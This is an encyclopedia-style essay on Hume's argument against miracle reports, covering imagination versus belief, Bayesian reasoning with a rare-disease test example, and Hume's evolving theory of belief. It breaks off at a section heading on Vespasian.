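# What can be imagined and what can rationally be believed: Hume on miracle reports and the probability of extraordinary claims

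## Imagining, believing and degrees of belief

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the problem of miracle reports is how far one person's word can establish an event that conflicts with everything else the hearer has experienced. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic form in 1748, in the tenth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He argued that testimony (any spoken or written report that something happened) can establish a miracle only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event it reports. Philosophers, clergymen and mathematicians have argued about that rule ever since. Much of the recent argument uses probability theory, and it also covers secular claims, including scientific results that contradict well-tested theory.

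Hume's example is a person who tells him that he saw "a dead man restored to life". It is easy to imagine the body lying still, then the eyes opening and the man sitting up. Believing that it happened is much harder, and to see why, it helps to separate three questions. Can one conceive of the event, that is, hold the idea in mind without taking it to be true? Could the event happen? And how confident should one be, given everything one knows, that it did happen? Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

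Philosophers often treat what we can imagine as evidence of what is possible. René Descartes argued that his mind and body were distinct because he could conceive of them existing apart. Even people who defend this kind of reasoning accept that it sometimes fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), and critics such as Peter van Inwagen doubt that imagination tells us much about scenarios far from everyday life. A mental image establishes very little, because the same image can fit different situations. An image of Elvis Presley could equally be of a very good impersonator, and an image of a man sitting up on his bier fits equally well whether he has been resurrected or his family mistook a coma for death.

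Showing that an event is credible takes more than showing that it is possible. Many possible events never happened, and philosophers disagree about whether there are possible events that no one could rationally believe had happened.

### What sets belief apart

People can imagine things at will but mostly cannot believe them at will. Neil Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, gives the example of a person juggling pineapples in front of you. You can imagine the juggler just by intending to, but you can't come to believe the juggler is there that way unless the intention moves you to hire one.

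Hume more or less thought that our inability to believe at will is just a limit of human psychology, like being unable to wiggle one's ears. He treated belief as something that happens to a person and, as a matter of fact, does not respond to the will. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), thought the limit went deeper. Most people cannot blush just by deciding to, but somebody might be able to, since nothing in the idea of a blush rules it out. Williams thought that nobody could believe at will, because belief aims at truth. If I could acquire a belief by choosing to, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know that about myself. It is then hard to see how, before the act, I could think of what I was about to produce as a belief, a state that purports to represent reality. The problem is worse afterwards, because I would have to regard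 the thing as true while knowing that I had it only because I picked it. So I could never knowingly count any case as a success, and Williams doubts that anyone could know they had an ability like that.

The argument has weak points, and the 2011 Harvard course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* contains several objections. One is that I know I can forget things, although I can never catch myself having forgotten a particular thing. A possible reply is that we don't forget on purpose. Another objection is that choice might have a role when the evidence leaves a question open. Rik Peels, in *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015), appeals to self-fulfilling beliefs, which are true because somebody holds them. For example, an athlete may clear the bar because she is confident that she will. These exceptions offer little help with reports of past events. Believing today that a man rose from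 the dead last year cannot make it true, and the evidence on that question is hardly balanced.

Williams grants that a person can acquire a belief by roundabout means. A man whose son has almost certainly drowned could ask a hypnotist to make him believe that his son is alive. If he wants his son to be alive, the plan makes no sense, since hypnosis cannot affect that. If he only wants relief from his misery, the plan is coherent but, in Williams's view, deeply irrational. It may also have no natural end, because he would have to get rid of each further belief that implies his son is dead.

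When a person's belief rests on evidence, they hold it because of certain other beliefs, and if they gave those up they would, other things being equal, give it up too. Someone who thinks that Greek speakers lived in ancient Crete because of certain excavations ought to become less sure on learning that the excavators faked their finds. Imagining doesn't depend on evidence in this way, so they can go on picturing whatever they like about Crete.

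Beliefs also guide what people do. In Williams's example, a man who walks onto a bridge with a firm step shows that he believes it is safe, provided that he does not want to end up in the river. Imagining affects action much less, and within narrow limits. Sinhababu points out that children who make mud pies do not usually eat the mud. Gendler calls this separation "quarantine". A person who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find the money at the cash machine. Quarantine can fail, as when someone who has been imagining a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door.

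Imagining can be as orderly as believing. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party with empty cups saw one of the cups tip over. They then treated that cup as empty and the others as still full. People draw consequences inside an imagined scene much as they draw them from beliefs, so a story can be detailed, consistent and easy to follow from one step to the next, yet entirely invented.

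Most philosophers of imagination think that imagining and believing are different kinds of mental state. In *Imaginative Beliefs*, Joshua Myers has recently argued that some imaginings are beliefs. He separates the attitude a person takes toward a thought from the format of the thought, which may be a picture or something more like a sentence. In his main example, Madelyn has leftover soup and wonders whether it will fit in a certain container. She pictures pouring it in, sees in her mind that it fits, and reaches for the container. Her mental picture depends on her evidence about the pot and the container, and she reasons from it and acts on it. Myers concludes that the picture is a belief because it plays the roles of one.

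The obvious objection is that imagining is voluntary and belief is not. Myers replies that Madelyn can picture the soup overflowing if she wants to, but the picture would then no longer be tied to her evidence and actions, so she cannot choose which of her pictures she believes. An opponent can still hold that Madelyn has two states, a picture and a separate belief about the soup, and Myers discusses versions of that reply in the last part of his paper. The dispute matters little to the question of miracles. Even if Myers is right, a picture counts as a belief only if it responds to evidence, so a picture of a dead man rising, prompted by someone's story, does not count until the hearer has some reason to think it accurate.

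### Credence and Bayes' rule

The discussion so far has treated belief as all or nothing, but people hold beliefs more or less strongly. Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strong beliefs should be and how they should change. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1763. Its basic notion is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it.

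Credences ought to obey the laws of probability, and a traditional argument for this uses bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false, a total of more than 1. If their credences set the prices they will accept for bets, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. They will spend $105 and get back $100 whatever happens. One objection is that some people hate betting and would refuse both tickets. Another is that losing money is a practical fault and not obviously a fault in one's beliefs. Bayesians have therefore looked for other foundations as well, though most accept the argument's conclusion.

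A person's credence before taking some evidence into account is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior. The person gets from one to the other by setting the credence of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1. The factor is the same for all because the evidence is true in each remaining possibility and so gives no reason to favour one over another.

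For comparing a claim with its denial there is a handier form of the same procedure, which uses odds in place of probabilities. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ P(E), and the probability that H is false given E has the same form, with "not H" in place of H. Divide the first by the second and P(E) cancels. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form, which Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, puts into words roughly as follows:

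**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio, P(E if H) ÷ P(E if not H), is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures only the strength of the evidence. The prior odds reflect how probable the claim was beforehand.

### A test for a rare disease

The rule has consequences that many people find surprising, and the standard example is a medical test. In *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, a lecture on Hume's argument, Peter Millican (2025) imagines a genetic disease that appears only in old age and affects one person in a million. This is the base rate, the frequency of the condition before anyone looks at a particular case. A test for the disease is correct 99.9% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Suppose someone tests positive. How worried should they be?

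If a billion people take the test, about 1,000 of them have the disease, and 999 of those test positive. The other 999,999,000 are healthy, but the test goes wrong for one in a thousand of them, which makes 999,999 false positives. Our patient is one of the 1,000,998 people with a positive result, of whom 999 are ill, so the chance that the patient has the disease is 1 in 1,002, or a bit less than 0.1%.

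The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 999 to 999,999, or 1 to 1,001.

The positive result is good evidence, because it makes the disease almost a thousand times more probable than before, and the patient would be wise to have another test. But a thousandfold increase on one in a million is still only one in a thousand. If the disease affected one person in a hundred, the same result from the same test would put the chance at about 91%. The chance of having the disease also falls quickly with a less accurate test. An article on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes a mutation that also affects one person in a million and a test that is 99% accurate. In that case, someone who tests positive should be about 10,000 times more confident of not being a carrier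 than of being one.

When a condition is rare, the chance that a positive result is correct depends almost entirely on how rarely the test gives false positives. If Millican's test missed half of the people who were ill but still gave a false positive for only one healthy person in a thousand, the likelihood ratio would fall to 500 and the chance of disease to about 1 in 2,000, which makes little practical difference. If the test instead went wrong only once in a million tests, the likelihood ratio would be 999,999, exactly enough to cancel the prior odds, and a patient who tested positive would have an even chance of being ill.

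### The test as a witness

Millican uses this example because a positive test result is evidence in the same way as a person's report that something happened. On his reading, Hume would ask the patient whether a mistaken test or the disease would be more surprising. The test is wrong once in a thousand times and the disease occurs once in a million, so a mistake is much less surprising, and the patient should think the test is more likely wrong than right.

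The same reasoning applies to a human witness. Someone who almost always tells the truth can still make a claim that is unlikely to be true. David Owen's *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities* (1987) distinguishes the reliability of a witness, which is the probability that they say a thing happened given that it did, from the credibility of their testimony, which is the probability that it happened given that they say so. In the medical case, the first is 99.9% and the second is under 0.1%. Treating them as the same ignores the base rate, an error that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Owen reads Hume as an early Bayesian who saw that one needs both the reliability of the witness and the prior probability of the event to judge testimony.

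The comparison has limits. A laboratory can measure how often its test is wrong by running it on people whose condition it already knows. The test also has only two possible results, so it can be wrong about a healthy person in only one way, whereas a person who is mistaken or lying could have said any number of other things. And doctors can count how many people have a disease, but there is no agreed count from which to take the prior for a dead man being restored to life. Bayesians disagree about what to do in such cases. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add that one should spread one's credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Everything that people have observed about the dead is an excellent reason not to, but the rule does not determine whether the credence should then be one in a billion or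 far smaller.

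## Hume on what turns an idea into a belief, 1739 to 1748

Hume began writing about the difference between imagining and believing in his first book, *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), nine years before he published his argument about miracles. He added an appendix in 1740, much of it about belief, and returned to the subject in the *Enquiry* of 1748. He thought the nature of belief was one of the greatest mysteries of philosophy, and that nobody before him had noticed it was hard to explain.

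In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, Hume imagines someone telling him that Julius Caesar died in his bed. Hume doesn't believe it, because Roman senators stabbed Caesar to death, but he understands it. He has the same ideas of the man, the bed and the death as the speaker. If he didn't, the two of them would be talking about different things and have nothing to disagree about. Hume then asks what the speaker has that he lacks.

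Hume thought the puzzle did not arise in mathematics, because nobody can conceive the opposite of a proved result. *Hume's Analysis of Belief*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives by the twentieth-century philosopher H. H. Price, gives the example that 17 is the square root of 289. Anyone who fully understands this accepts it. Price adds that people often don't fully understand, which is how a mathematician can have a hunch about a theorem before proving it. But fully understanding a claim about a matter of fact does not settle whether we believe it, since we can conceive of Caesar dying in bed as easily as of his murder.

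### What the believer does not add

Hume denies that the speaker comes to believe Caesar died in bed by adding a further idea, that it really happened, to the thought of it. One of his reasons is that he thinks there is no separate idea of existence to add. He distinguishes impressions, which are sensations and emotions as we have them, from ideas, which are the fainter copies of impressions that we think with. An idea of existence would have to be a copy of some impression. But in *Of the idea of existence, and of external existence*, Hume argues that we conceive whatever we perceive or think of as existing. A special impression of existence would therefore have to accompany every perception, and he denies that any two distinct impressions are inseparable in that way. He concludes that thinking of a thing is the same as thinking of it as existing, so picturing an existing chair is no different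 from picturing a chair.

That argument depends on the doctrine that every idea copies an impression, but Hume's other argument does not. People can combine ideas as they like, for example by putting a man's head on a horse's body. If belief were an additional idea, they could add it to this combination and believe in centaurs at will, which nobody can do. Hume takes this inability as evidence that belief is not an additional idea.

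The difference must then lie in how the person conceives the idea. In 1739 Hume thought two ideas of the same object could differ only in their "force and vivacity". He compared an idea to a shade of colour, which can become brighter and remain the same shade, while any other change makes it a different one. Belief changes the idea without changing its object, so it can only make the idea livelier. Hume therefore defined a belief as "A lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". The comparison with colour is shaky because, as some modern readers have pointed out, a brighter shade is arguably a different shade.

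Hume also describes two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history. They get the same ideas in the same order, but he thinks the one who believes it has a livelier conception of the events and enters further into the characters' concerns. H. H. Price remarks that Hume was a historian and a tough-minded Scot, and that other readers might react the opposite way.

### How custom produces belief

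The definition mentions a present impression because Hume thought a believed idea had to get its force from somewhere. Suppose someone sees a fire across a room and believes it is hot. Whenever they have been close enough to a flame to feel anything, they have felt heat, and this repetition has given them a habit, which Hume calls custom, of passing in thought from flame to heat. Now they see a flame, with the force that all sensations have, and custom leads them to the idea of heat. Some of that force passes to the idea, which becomes almost as strong as a feeling of heat, and in having it they believe the fire is hot. Hume compares such connections to "pipes or canals".

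To support this account, Hume removes one element at a time in *Of the causes of belief*. Without past experience, the sight of a flame would not lead anyone to expect heat. Someone who only thinks of a flame still goes on to think of heat, but does not come to believe that anything hot is nearby. Hume also finds no step of reasoning between seeing the flame and expecting heat. Similarly, a traveller who stops at a river does not first recall cases of people sinking in water. These "experiments", as he calls them, are observations of his own mind and of everyday life, and they fit simple expectations like the traveller's very well.

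Hume applies the same account to distant things. In *Of the effects of other relations and other habits*, he says that he neither sees nor remembers Rome, but believes in it because of what travellers have told him and historians have written. The words he heard or read are the impressions, and his experience of people connects their words with the facts, so testimony is evidence just as smoke is evidence of fire.

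If an idea loses some force at each step away from the original impression, belief in Caesar's existence should have faded over centuries of copying. Hume answers in *Of unphilosophical probability* that the steps are nearly all alike, one copyist or printer after another, so the mind passes over them as if they were few. This may explain why people stay confident, but it does not show that they should, because copyists who all work in the same way can still make mistakes.

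Ideas also bring one another to mind because their objects are alike or close together, and H. H. Price asks why these links do not produce belief as well. A cloud shaped like a dragon makes him think of a dragon, and driving through Doncaster reminds him of the circus elephants he once saw there, but he does not believe that either is present. Hume's answer is that such links are feeble and changeable. We need not think of a dragon when we see the cloud, and tomorrow it may remind us of something else, whereas a flame makes us think of heat every time. Hume accepts that likeness and closeness can strengthen a belief we already have.

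### The objection from poetry

If belief is a lively idea, whatever makes ideas lively enough should produce belief, and poets are very good at making ideas lively. Hume saw this problem in *Of the influence of belief* (1739), where he wrote that a poet in full enthusiasm has "a counterfeit belief" and even a kind of vision of what he describes, but that the least reflection dispels it. On this view, the ideas a poem produces differ from beliefs only in degree, and a good enough poem brings them close to belief.

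But many fictions are livelier than many beliefs. Jacovides (2024), in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, compares imagining Dracula biting Lucy with believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware. Nearly everyone will find the first more vivid, and people who are certain of the second may have no mental picture of Dover.

By 1740 Hume agreed. In a new passage for the same place in the *Treatise*, he says that a poem may show us its object "in more lively colours" than a history does. But the ideas we get from poetry feel different from those we get by reasoning, even when the reasoning makes something only slightly probable. As evidence, he points out that terror is disagreeable in real life but can be a pleasure in a tragedy, so the ideas that cause it must differ too. He adds that the liveliness of ideas in poetry comes from the person's mood, whereas in belief it comes from a customary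 connection with something present. He thinks readers notice that eloquence could enliven any idea, true or false, and so they only "lend" themselves to the story.

In the *Appendix*, Hume also admits he was wrong to say that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity. He writes that it would have been nearer the truth to say that they can differ only in feeling. He calls the error minor and mentions it in the same paragraph as a mistake about how we judge distances. But his 1739 argument for his definition of belief depended on the original claim, so he now needed a different argument.

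His new argument is that belief must be either an additional idea or a feeling, and since it cannot be an additional idea, for the reasons already given, it must be a feeling. He illustrates this in a passage added to *Of the impressions of the senses and memory*. Two men took part in the same event, and one has forgotten it. His friend describes the time, place and company. The forgetful man follows the description but takes it as he would a fiction, until one detail makes him remember everything. His ideas are the same as before, but now they feel different and he believes them.

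Hume also denied that the feeling is a separate impression attached to the idea, in the way he thought desire is attached to the idea of a pleasure. When we see a pair of legs walking and something hides the rest of the body, we believe at once that there is a head and a trunk, and we notice no extra sensation. Jacovides replies that this counts equally against Hume's own view. If there is nothing special to notice, it is hard to see how a special feeling could make the thought a belief.

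Hume's *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts* (1748) still treats belief as a feeling but drops his earlier discussion of poets. We can easily conceive of a billiard ball stopping when it hits another, but this conception feels very different from that of the second ball moving off. Hume now doubts that anyone could define this feeling, just as no one could define cold for a creature that had never felt it. He calls "belief" its "true and proper name" and thinks other words, such as "vivid", "firm" and "steady", only come near it.

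Interpreters disagree about how much Hume changed his mind. Emily Kress thinks his view stayed the same in substance, since he presents the Appendix mostly as a correction of badly chosen expressions, and his official definition of belief does not mention a special kind of vivacity. Jacovides answers that the definition dates from 1739 and that Hume later withdrew the premise behind it. The texts better support Jacovides.

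It is less clear whether the rest of the theory survives. In the 1739 version, the sight of the flame can pass its force on to the idea of heat because sensations and beliefs share one quality in different amounts. If belief is some other feeling, it is unclear what the sight of the flame passes on. Justin Broackes thinks Hume slid back into his old view because he needed it here, while Frances Dauer thinks he never faced the consequences of the new one. Jacovides solves the problem by distinguishing two kinds of vivacity. One is the brightness of mental imagery, which good poetry has, and the other is the force of what we take to be real. Sensations have both, and can pass on the force without the brightness.

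This saves the mechanism but leaves the definition nearly empty, because it defines a belief as an idea with the kind of force that makes it a belief. Jacovides accepts that this is a worry, and replies that the wider theory still substantially explains where the force comes from and how it spreads. That seems right, but then the account of custom provides most of the theory's explanation, and the exact nature of the feeling matters much less.

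### Beliefs without pictures

Critics often object that we can have vivid images without believing and can believe without having images. H. H. Price thinks Hume knew this. Hume uses "idea" for a mental picture, but also for a concept or for something that can be true or false. If believing were just having a vivid picture, he would not have found belief so hard to describe. So the fact that beliefs can be dull and novels gripping counts against the word "lively" in the 1739 definition more than against the later theory. Experiments are needed to determine whether vivid imagining nevertheless makes people more likely to believe.

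General beliefs are harder for Hume to explain. A person can believe that water expands when it freezes while looking at a desk and listening to traffic, impressions that have nothing to do with water. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that such a belief is a habit of forming particular beliefs, so that believing that all flames are hot means being ready to believe that each flame one meets is hot. H. H. Price objects that habits, unlike beliefs, cannot contradict each other. If you believe that whales are mammals and I believe that they are fish, at least one of us is wrong, but it makes no sense to call a habit true or false.

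He also describes a classical scholar who decides, after half a lifetime of study, that Homer was a real person. At that moment the scholar feels rather cold and can hear a pigeon, but these impressions have no bearing on Homer. Hume could reply that the scholar presumably remembers the evidence, since he lets memories take the place of present sensations. But people often keep a belief long after they have forgotten why they hold it, and then they have no relevant memory either.

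Many later philosophers stopped trying to define belief by a feeling. R. B. Braithwaite held that to believe a flame is hot is to be disposed to act as if it were, and a person can have that disposition while asleep or thinking about something else. Hume comes close to this view when he says that belief makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions". In a passage on the afterlife, he remarks that sensible Catholics condemn the Gunpowder Plot and the St Bartholomew's Day massacre as cruel, although they say that the intended victims deserve infinite punishment after death. He concludes that they do not really believe what they say about the next life. He bases this on how they judge and behave, without asking what they feel.

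### How a wise person can proportion a feeling

In the essay on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume writes that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. It is not obvious how anyone could do this if belief is an involuntary feeling. In the same book he says that, in the right circumstances, we can no more avoid believing than we can avoid loving someone who has done us good. In the *Treatise* he had called probable reasoning "nothing but a species of sensation".

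Hume thought that the same psychological processes produce both sound and unsound beliefs. Liars who repeat their lies often enough come to believe them. He attributed more than half of people's opinions to education, by which he meant the repetition of ideas from childhood. Pilgrims return from Mecca or the Holy Land with stronger faith, and he says that remembering the places has "the same influence on the vulgar as a new argument", though seeing the River Jordan is no evidence that anyone parted it. This raises the question of whether Hume can say anything more about a person who feels convinced by a miracle story and one who doesn't than that they feel differently.

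Hume can say that custom largely proportions belief to evidence without our deciding to. Long, uniform experience produces a strong habit and a firm belief, while short or mixed experience produces weak ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, this is his distinction between "proofs", which leave no doubt, and "probabilities", which leave some. We are sure that the sun will rise tomorrow, but only fairly confident that a painkiller that usually works will cure today's headache. This explains ordinary expectations, but not the pilgrim, whose confidence has grown without new evidence.

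H. H. Price judges the pilgrim's belief by its cause. On his reading, a belief about matters of fact is reasonable only so far as it comes from experience of things that regularly go together. Having once seen a bull behind a hedge is a poor reason to think there is one there now, but having seen one every time on many walks down the lane is a good reason. A trip to Jerusalem would reasonably strengthen belief in biblical miracles if extraordinary events were always happening there.

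This gives Hume a standard, though one may ask why it should come from experience of regularities. In 1748 he says that custom keeps our expectations in step with nature, a match he calls "a kind of pre-established harmony", and that without it we could not feed or protect ourselves. But our only grounds for believing in this match are that custom has worked so far, and Hume himself had argued that no reasoning can take us from past cases to future ones. So his defence will not persuade someone who doubts experience altogether, but it is much stronger against someone who trusts experience about rivers and fire and then ignores it when judging a story about a prophet.

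In *Of unphilosophical probability*, Hume explains how people correct themselves. A man hung from a high tower in an iron cage trembles even though he knows the iron will hold, because he has so often connected heights with falling. Prejudice works similarly, so that someone who has decided the Irish have no wit will find an Irishman dull even while enjoying his conversation. In each case habit has led the person to apply a rule to a case that only looks similar. But people can also learn from experience that such quick judgements often go wrong, and which circumstances really make a difference. This gives them a second, better-founded rule for checking the first. Hume says that ordinary people mostly follow the first rule and wise people the second. In 1740 he added that reflection on general rules stops us from believing more strongly every time an idea becomes livelier.

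The second rule is also a product of custom, as Hume admits. He says sceptics may enjoy seeing a principle of human nature first threaten to overturn philosophy and then rescue it. But a person can check their beliefs on purpose. Hickerson (2013) argues in *What the Wise Ought Believe* that, for Hume, being wise must be voluntary to some degree, since reflection is part of what separates the wise from the vulgar. This can be true even if nobody can believe at will. I cannot choose to be less convinced, but I can choose to look for contrary cases and ask where my conviction came from, and my confidence may then change. Unlike a man who asks a hypnotist to make him believe that his son is alive, someone who goes back over the evidence does not know in advance what they will end up believing.

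Hume thought that people especially needed this kind of checking when they listened to one another. He held that we ought to trust reports as far as our experience of human honesty supports them, but found that people go much further and believe tales even of "apparitions, enchantments, and prodigies". He thought this happened because a description resembles the event, so we pass too easily from one to the other. Other kinds of evidence need not resemble what they point to, as smoke does not look like fire. Astonishment makes us still more credulous because the excitement enlivens the idea, which is why quacks win more trust with magnificent promises than with modest ones. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should therefore expect the story to feel more convincing than the evidence justifies. They have to set aside the teller's skill and their own amazement, and ask how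 often people who report such things are right.

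## Hume's argument against miracle reports, 1748

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), had already discussed how far to believe a witness whose report conflicts with ordinary experience. He thought our confidence in a report should depend on the quality of the testimony and on what people commonly observe in similar cases. If everyone in England says that it froze last winter, testimony and experience agree, and we can hardly doubt it. When they conflict, our confidence should fall, although Locke did not think anyone could give exact rules for how far. He also thought that a report becomes weaker evidence each time one person passes it to another, and pointed out that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy.

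Locke allowed one exception, which Hume refused, for supernatural events that suit God's purposes. Locke wrote that the strangeness of such an event does not lessen the force of good testimony, and may even make the event easier to believe. He could therefore treat the reported miracles of Jesus as evidence for Christianity, as Nathan Rockwood explains in *Locke on Reason, Revelation, and Miracles*.

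In *Of Miracles*, Hume models his argument on one that John Tillotson, a seventeenth-century Archbishop of Canterbury, made against the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of communion become the body and blood of Christ. In Hume's version, Christians accept scripture because the apostles saw Jesus perform miracles. The authority of scripture is therefore no better than the evidence of the apostles' senses, and it is worse for later generations, who have the story at second hand. But anyone at communion can see and taste that the bread is still bread, so even if scripture clearly taught the doctrine, a believer would be trusting weaker evidence over stronger. Tillotson also observes in *Sermons, and discourses some of which never before printed* (1687) that a further miracle would not help to prove the doctrine, because a person "hath onely the evidence of his senses" that the miracle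 took place.

Hume kept the principle that weaker evidence cannot defeat stronger, and used it to compare testimony with experience. He had thought of the argument in the 1730s, while living at La Flèche in France and writing the *Treatise*. A Jesuit told him about a miracle in the local convent, and when Hume disputed it, the Jesuit answered that his reasoning could not be sound, because it would count against the Gospels as much as against Catholic miracles. Hume later wrote, as a joke, that he thought it proper to accept this as a sufficient answer. He was quite willing to accept that his argument counted against the Gospels. According to John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), a hostile study of the essay, Hume sent a draft to his cousin Henry Home in 1737 but left the argument out of the *Treatise* for fear of giving offence.

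### Part I: weighing a witness against experience

Hume begins by saying that experience is our only guide to matters of fact but sometimes misleads us. Anyone in Britain would expect better weather in a week of June than in a week of December, and would occasionally be wrong. He concludes that we should believe in proportion to the evidence. The evidence may amount to a proof or, where experience is mixed, only a probability. We measure the strength of a probability by subtracting the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong expectation.

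Subtraction, taken literally, is a poor measure of the strength of evidence. A hundred cases against fifty and 1,050 against 1,000 both leave a remainder of fifty, but the first ratio is two to one and the second is nearly even. Hume's argument depends only on the looser idea that evidence on one side reduces the force of evidence on the other.

He then turns to testimony, which he argues, as in the *Treatise*, we trust only because of experience. We have found that people usually have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without that experience we would trust nobody's word, and we give no weight to that of a delirious man or a notorious liar. Experience also teaches us to be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few in number, stand to gain from being believed, hesitate, or insist too violently.

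We also have reason to doubt a report when the event is unusual. Our experience that witnesses are generally right then conflicts with our experience that such events seldom happen, and each weakens the other. The Romans had a proverb about stories they would not believe even from Cato, who was famous for his integrity.

Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. According to Earman, Hume adapted it from Locke's story about a king of Siam. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. This is consistent, since good reasoning from limited evidence can lead to a false conclusion, and stronger testimony should have changed the prince's mind. It is harder to explain why frost was not a miracle for him, given that all the water he had ever seen was liquid.

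In a footnote Hume answers that frost was unlike anything in the prince's experience but did not contradict it, because he had never seen water in a Russian winter. He could not have worked it out by analogy either, since water turns hard all at once at the freezing point instead of thickening gradually as the weather gets colder. The prince should have called frost extraordinary and asked for strong testimony, without calling it contrary to nature.

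This answer depends on what counts as the same circumstances. A Christian can say that Hume has no experience of what happens to a dead man when God intervenes, just as the prince had no experience of cold. Millican draws this comparison in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. Hume could reply that the prince can travel to Moscow in January and watch the river freeze, while nobody can take us to a place where the dead rise. This difference is real but concerns what the prince could find out later. When he first heard about frost, he had only his own experience and a stranger's word.

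Hume next supposes that the event is miraculous, and that the testimony is so good that, considered alone, it amounts to a proof. We would then have "proof against proof", and the stronger should win, though with its force reduced by the other. Hume thought that one proof could lose to another because proofs differ in strength, as he said in a letter to the minister Hugh Blair.

### What counts as a miracle

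Hume defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". An apparently healthy man's sudden death is not a miracle, because people have often seen such deaths, but a dead man coming to life would be one, because nobody has ever observed it "in any age or country". Uniform experience therefore counts against every miracle, or we would not call it one. Hume concludes that the case against a miracle is as strong as any argument from experience could be.

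Hume defines a miracle more fully in a footnote as a transgression of a law of nature by the will of God or by the action of "some invisible agent". This covers events that are ordinary in themselves, such as rain, if they happen whenever a certain person commands them. An event can be a miracle even if nobody notices it. For Hume, raising a feather when the wind is very slightly too weak to lift it is as real a miracle as raising a house. Locke, by contrast, had defined a miracle in *A Discourse of Miracles* partly by the spectator's opinion of what is contrary to nature, and accepted that one event could be a miracle to one person and not to another.

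The short definition makes miracles impossible if a law of nature has no exceptions, since nothing could violate such a law. Hume would then have had no need to discuss witnesses. Earman suggests that for Hume's purposes a law is a "presumptive law", a generalisation that people have checked in many cases without finding an exception. One example is "Nobody who has died returns to life". A man who rose from the dead would break this law, and saying that he did is not contradictory.

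The English philosopher C. D. Broad raised another difficulty in *Hume's Theory of the Credibility of Miracles* (1917). In the Bible, the Witch of Endor raises Samuel and Christ raises Lazarus, and most people would call both events miracles. If a miracle must contradict all experience, the raising of Lazarus cannot be one, because Samuel had already been raised. But then it is not a law that the dead stay dead, so the raising of Samuel was not a miracle either. Hume's fuller definition would avoid this problem, since God could suspend the same law twice, but Broad points out that Hume doesn't use the part about God in his argument.

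Part I ends with Hume's maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. When someone tells him that he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person is lying or mistaken or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be "the greater miracle". Even if the testimony is stronger than the evidence against the miracle, he should believe it only as strongly as the difference between the two warrants.

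Philosophers disagree about how to put this into a formula, but Millican identifies a fault that can be seen without one. Hume writes as if a kind of testimony had a certain force whatever the witness says. But the hearer needs to know how likely people would be to give this particular report if the event had not happened. That likelihood varies with the story, because some falsehoods are much more tempting to tell than others. Hume discusses those temptations in Part II.

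### Part II: four reasons for distrust

In Part I, Hume granted that the testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. In Part II, he says that this was far too generous, because no miracle has ever had testimony of that quality.

Hume's first reason is that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of the right kind. They would need the sense and education not to fool themselves, an honesty beyond suspicion, and reputations they would lose if caught lying. The event would also have to happen publicly, in a well-known part of the world, where people could hardly fail to expose a fraud.

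The second reason is the love of surprise and wonder that Hume had already described in the *Treatise*. We readily reject a moderately unlikely story, but may accept an utterly absurd one more easily because it is absurd. Even people who do not believe such stories like to repeat them and see others amazed. Hume compares these stories to rumours of marriage in country towns, where the whole neighbourhood pairs off two young people of similar rank as soon as they have met twice. Sensible people ignore such gossip until they have better evidence. Religion adds motives beyond the pleasure of telling the story. A believer may imagine things, knowingly lie for a holy cause, or like the idea of being a prophet.

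Thirdly, Hume says that miracle stories abound among "ignorant and barbarous nations", or come down to civilised ones from barbarous ancestors. His language is contemptuous, but he makes a useful point about how easily people can check a story. Alexander, a false prophet of the second century, began his career in Paphlagonia, a remote region in what is now Turkey. Few people there could expose him, and the story had grown by the time it reached Rome, where the emperor Marcus Aurelius trusted his prophecies about a military campaign. Hume thinks that if Alexander had started in Athens, its philosophers would have spread the truth throughout the empire. The satirist Lucian did expose him, but only because Lucian happened to travel through the region.

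Finally, Hume argues that a miracle supporting one religion counts against every rival religion, and so against the rivals' miracles. He compares this to a judge hearing two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time. Broad noticed that this argument needs an unstated premise, that miracles occur only in the true religion. Early Christians rejected that premise and explained pagan miracles as the work of devils. The argument also covers only miracles offered as support for a religion, not strange events in general. Still, most of the world's religions cannot all be true, so many of their miracle stories must have misled people about which religion to believe.

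### Vespasian, the doorkeeper and the tomb in Paris

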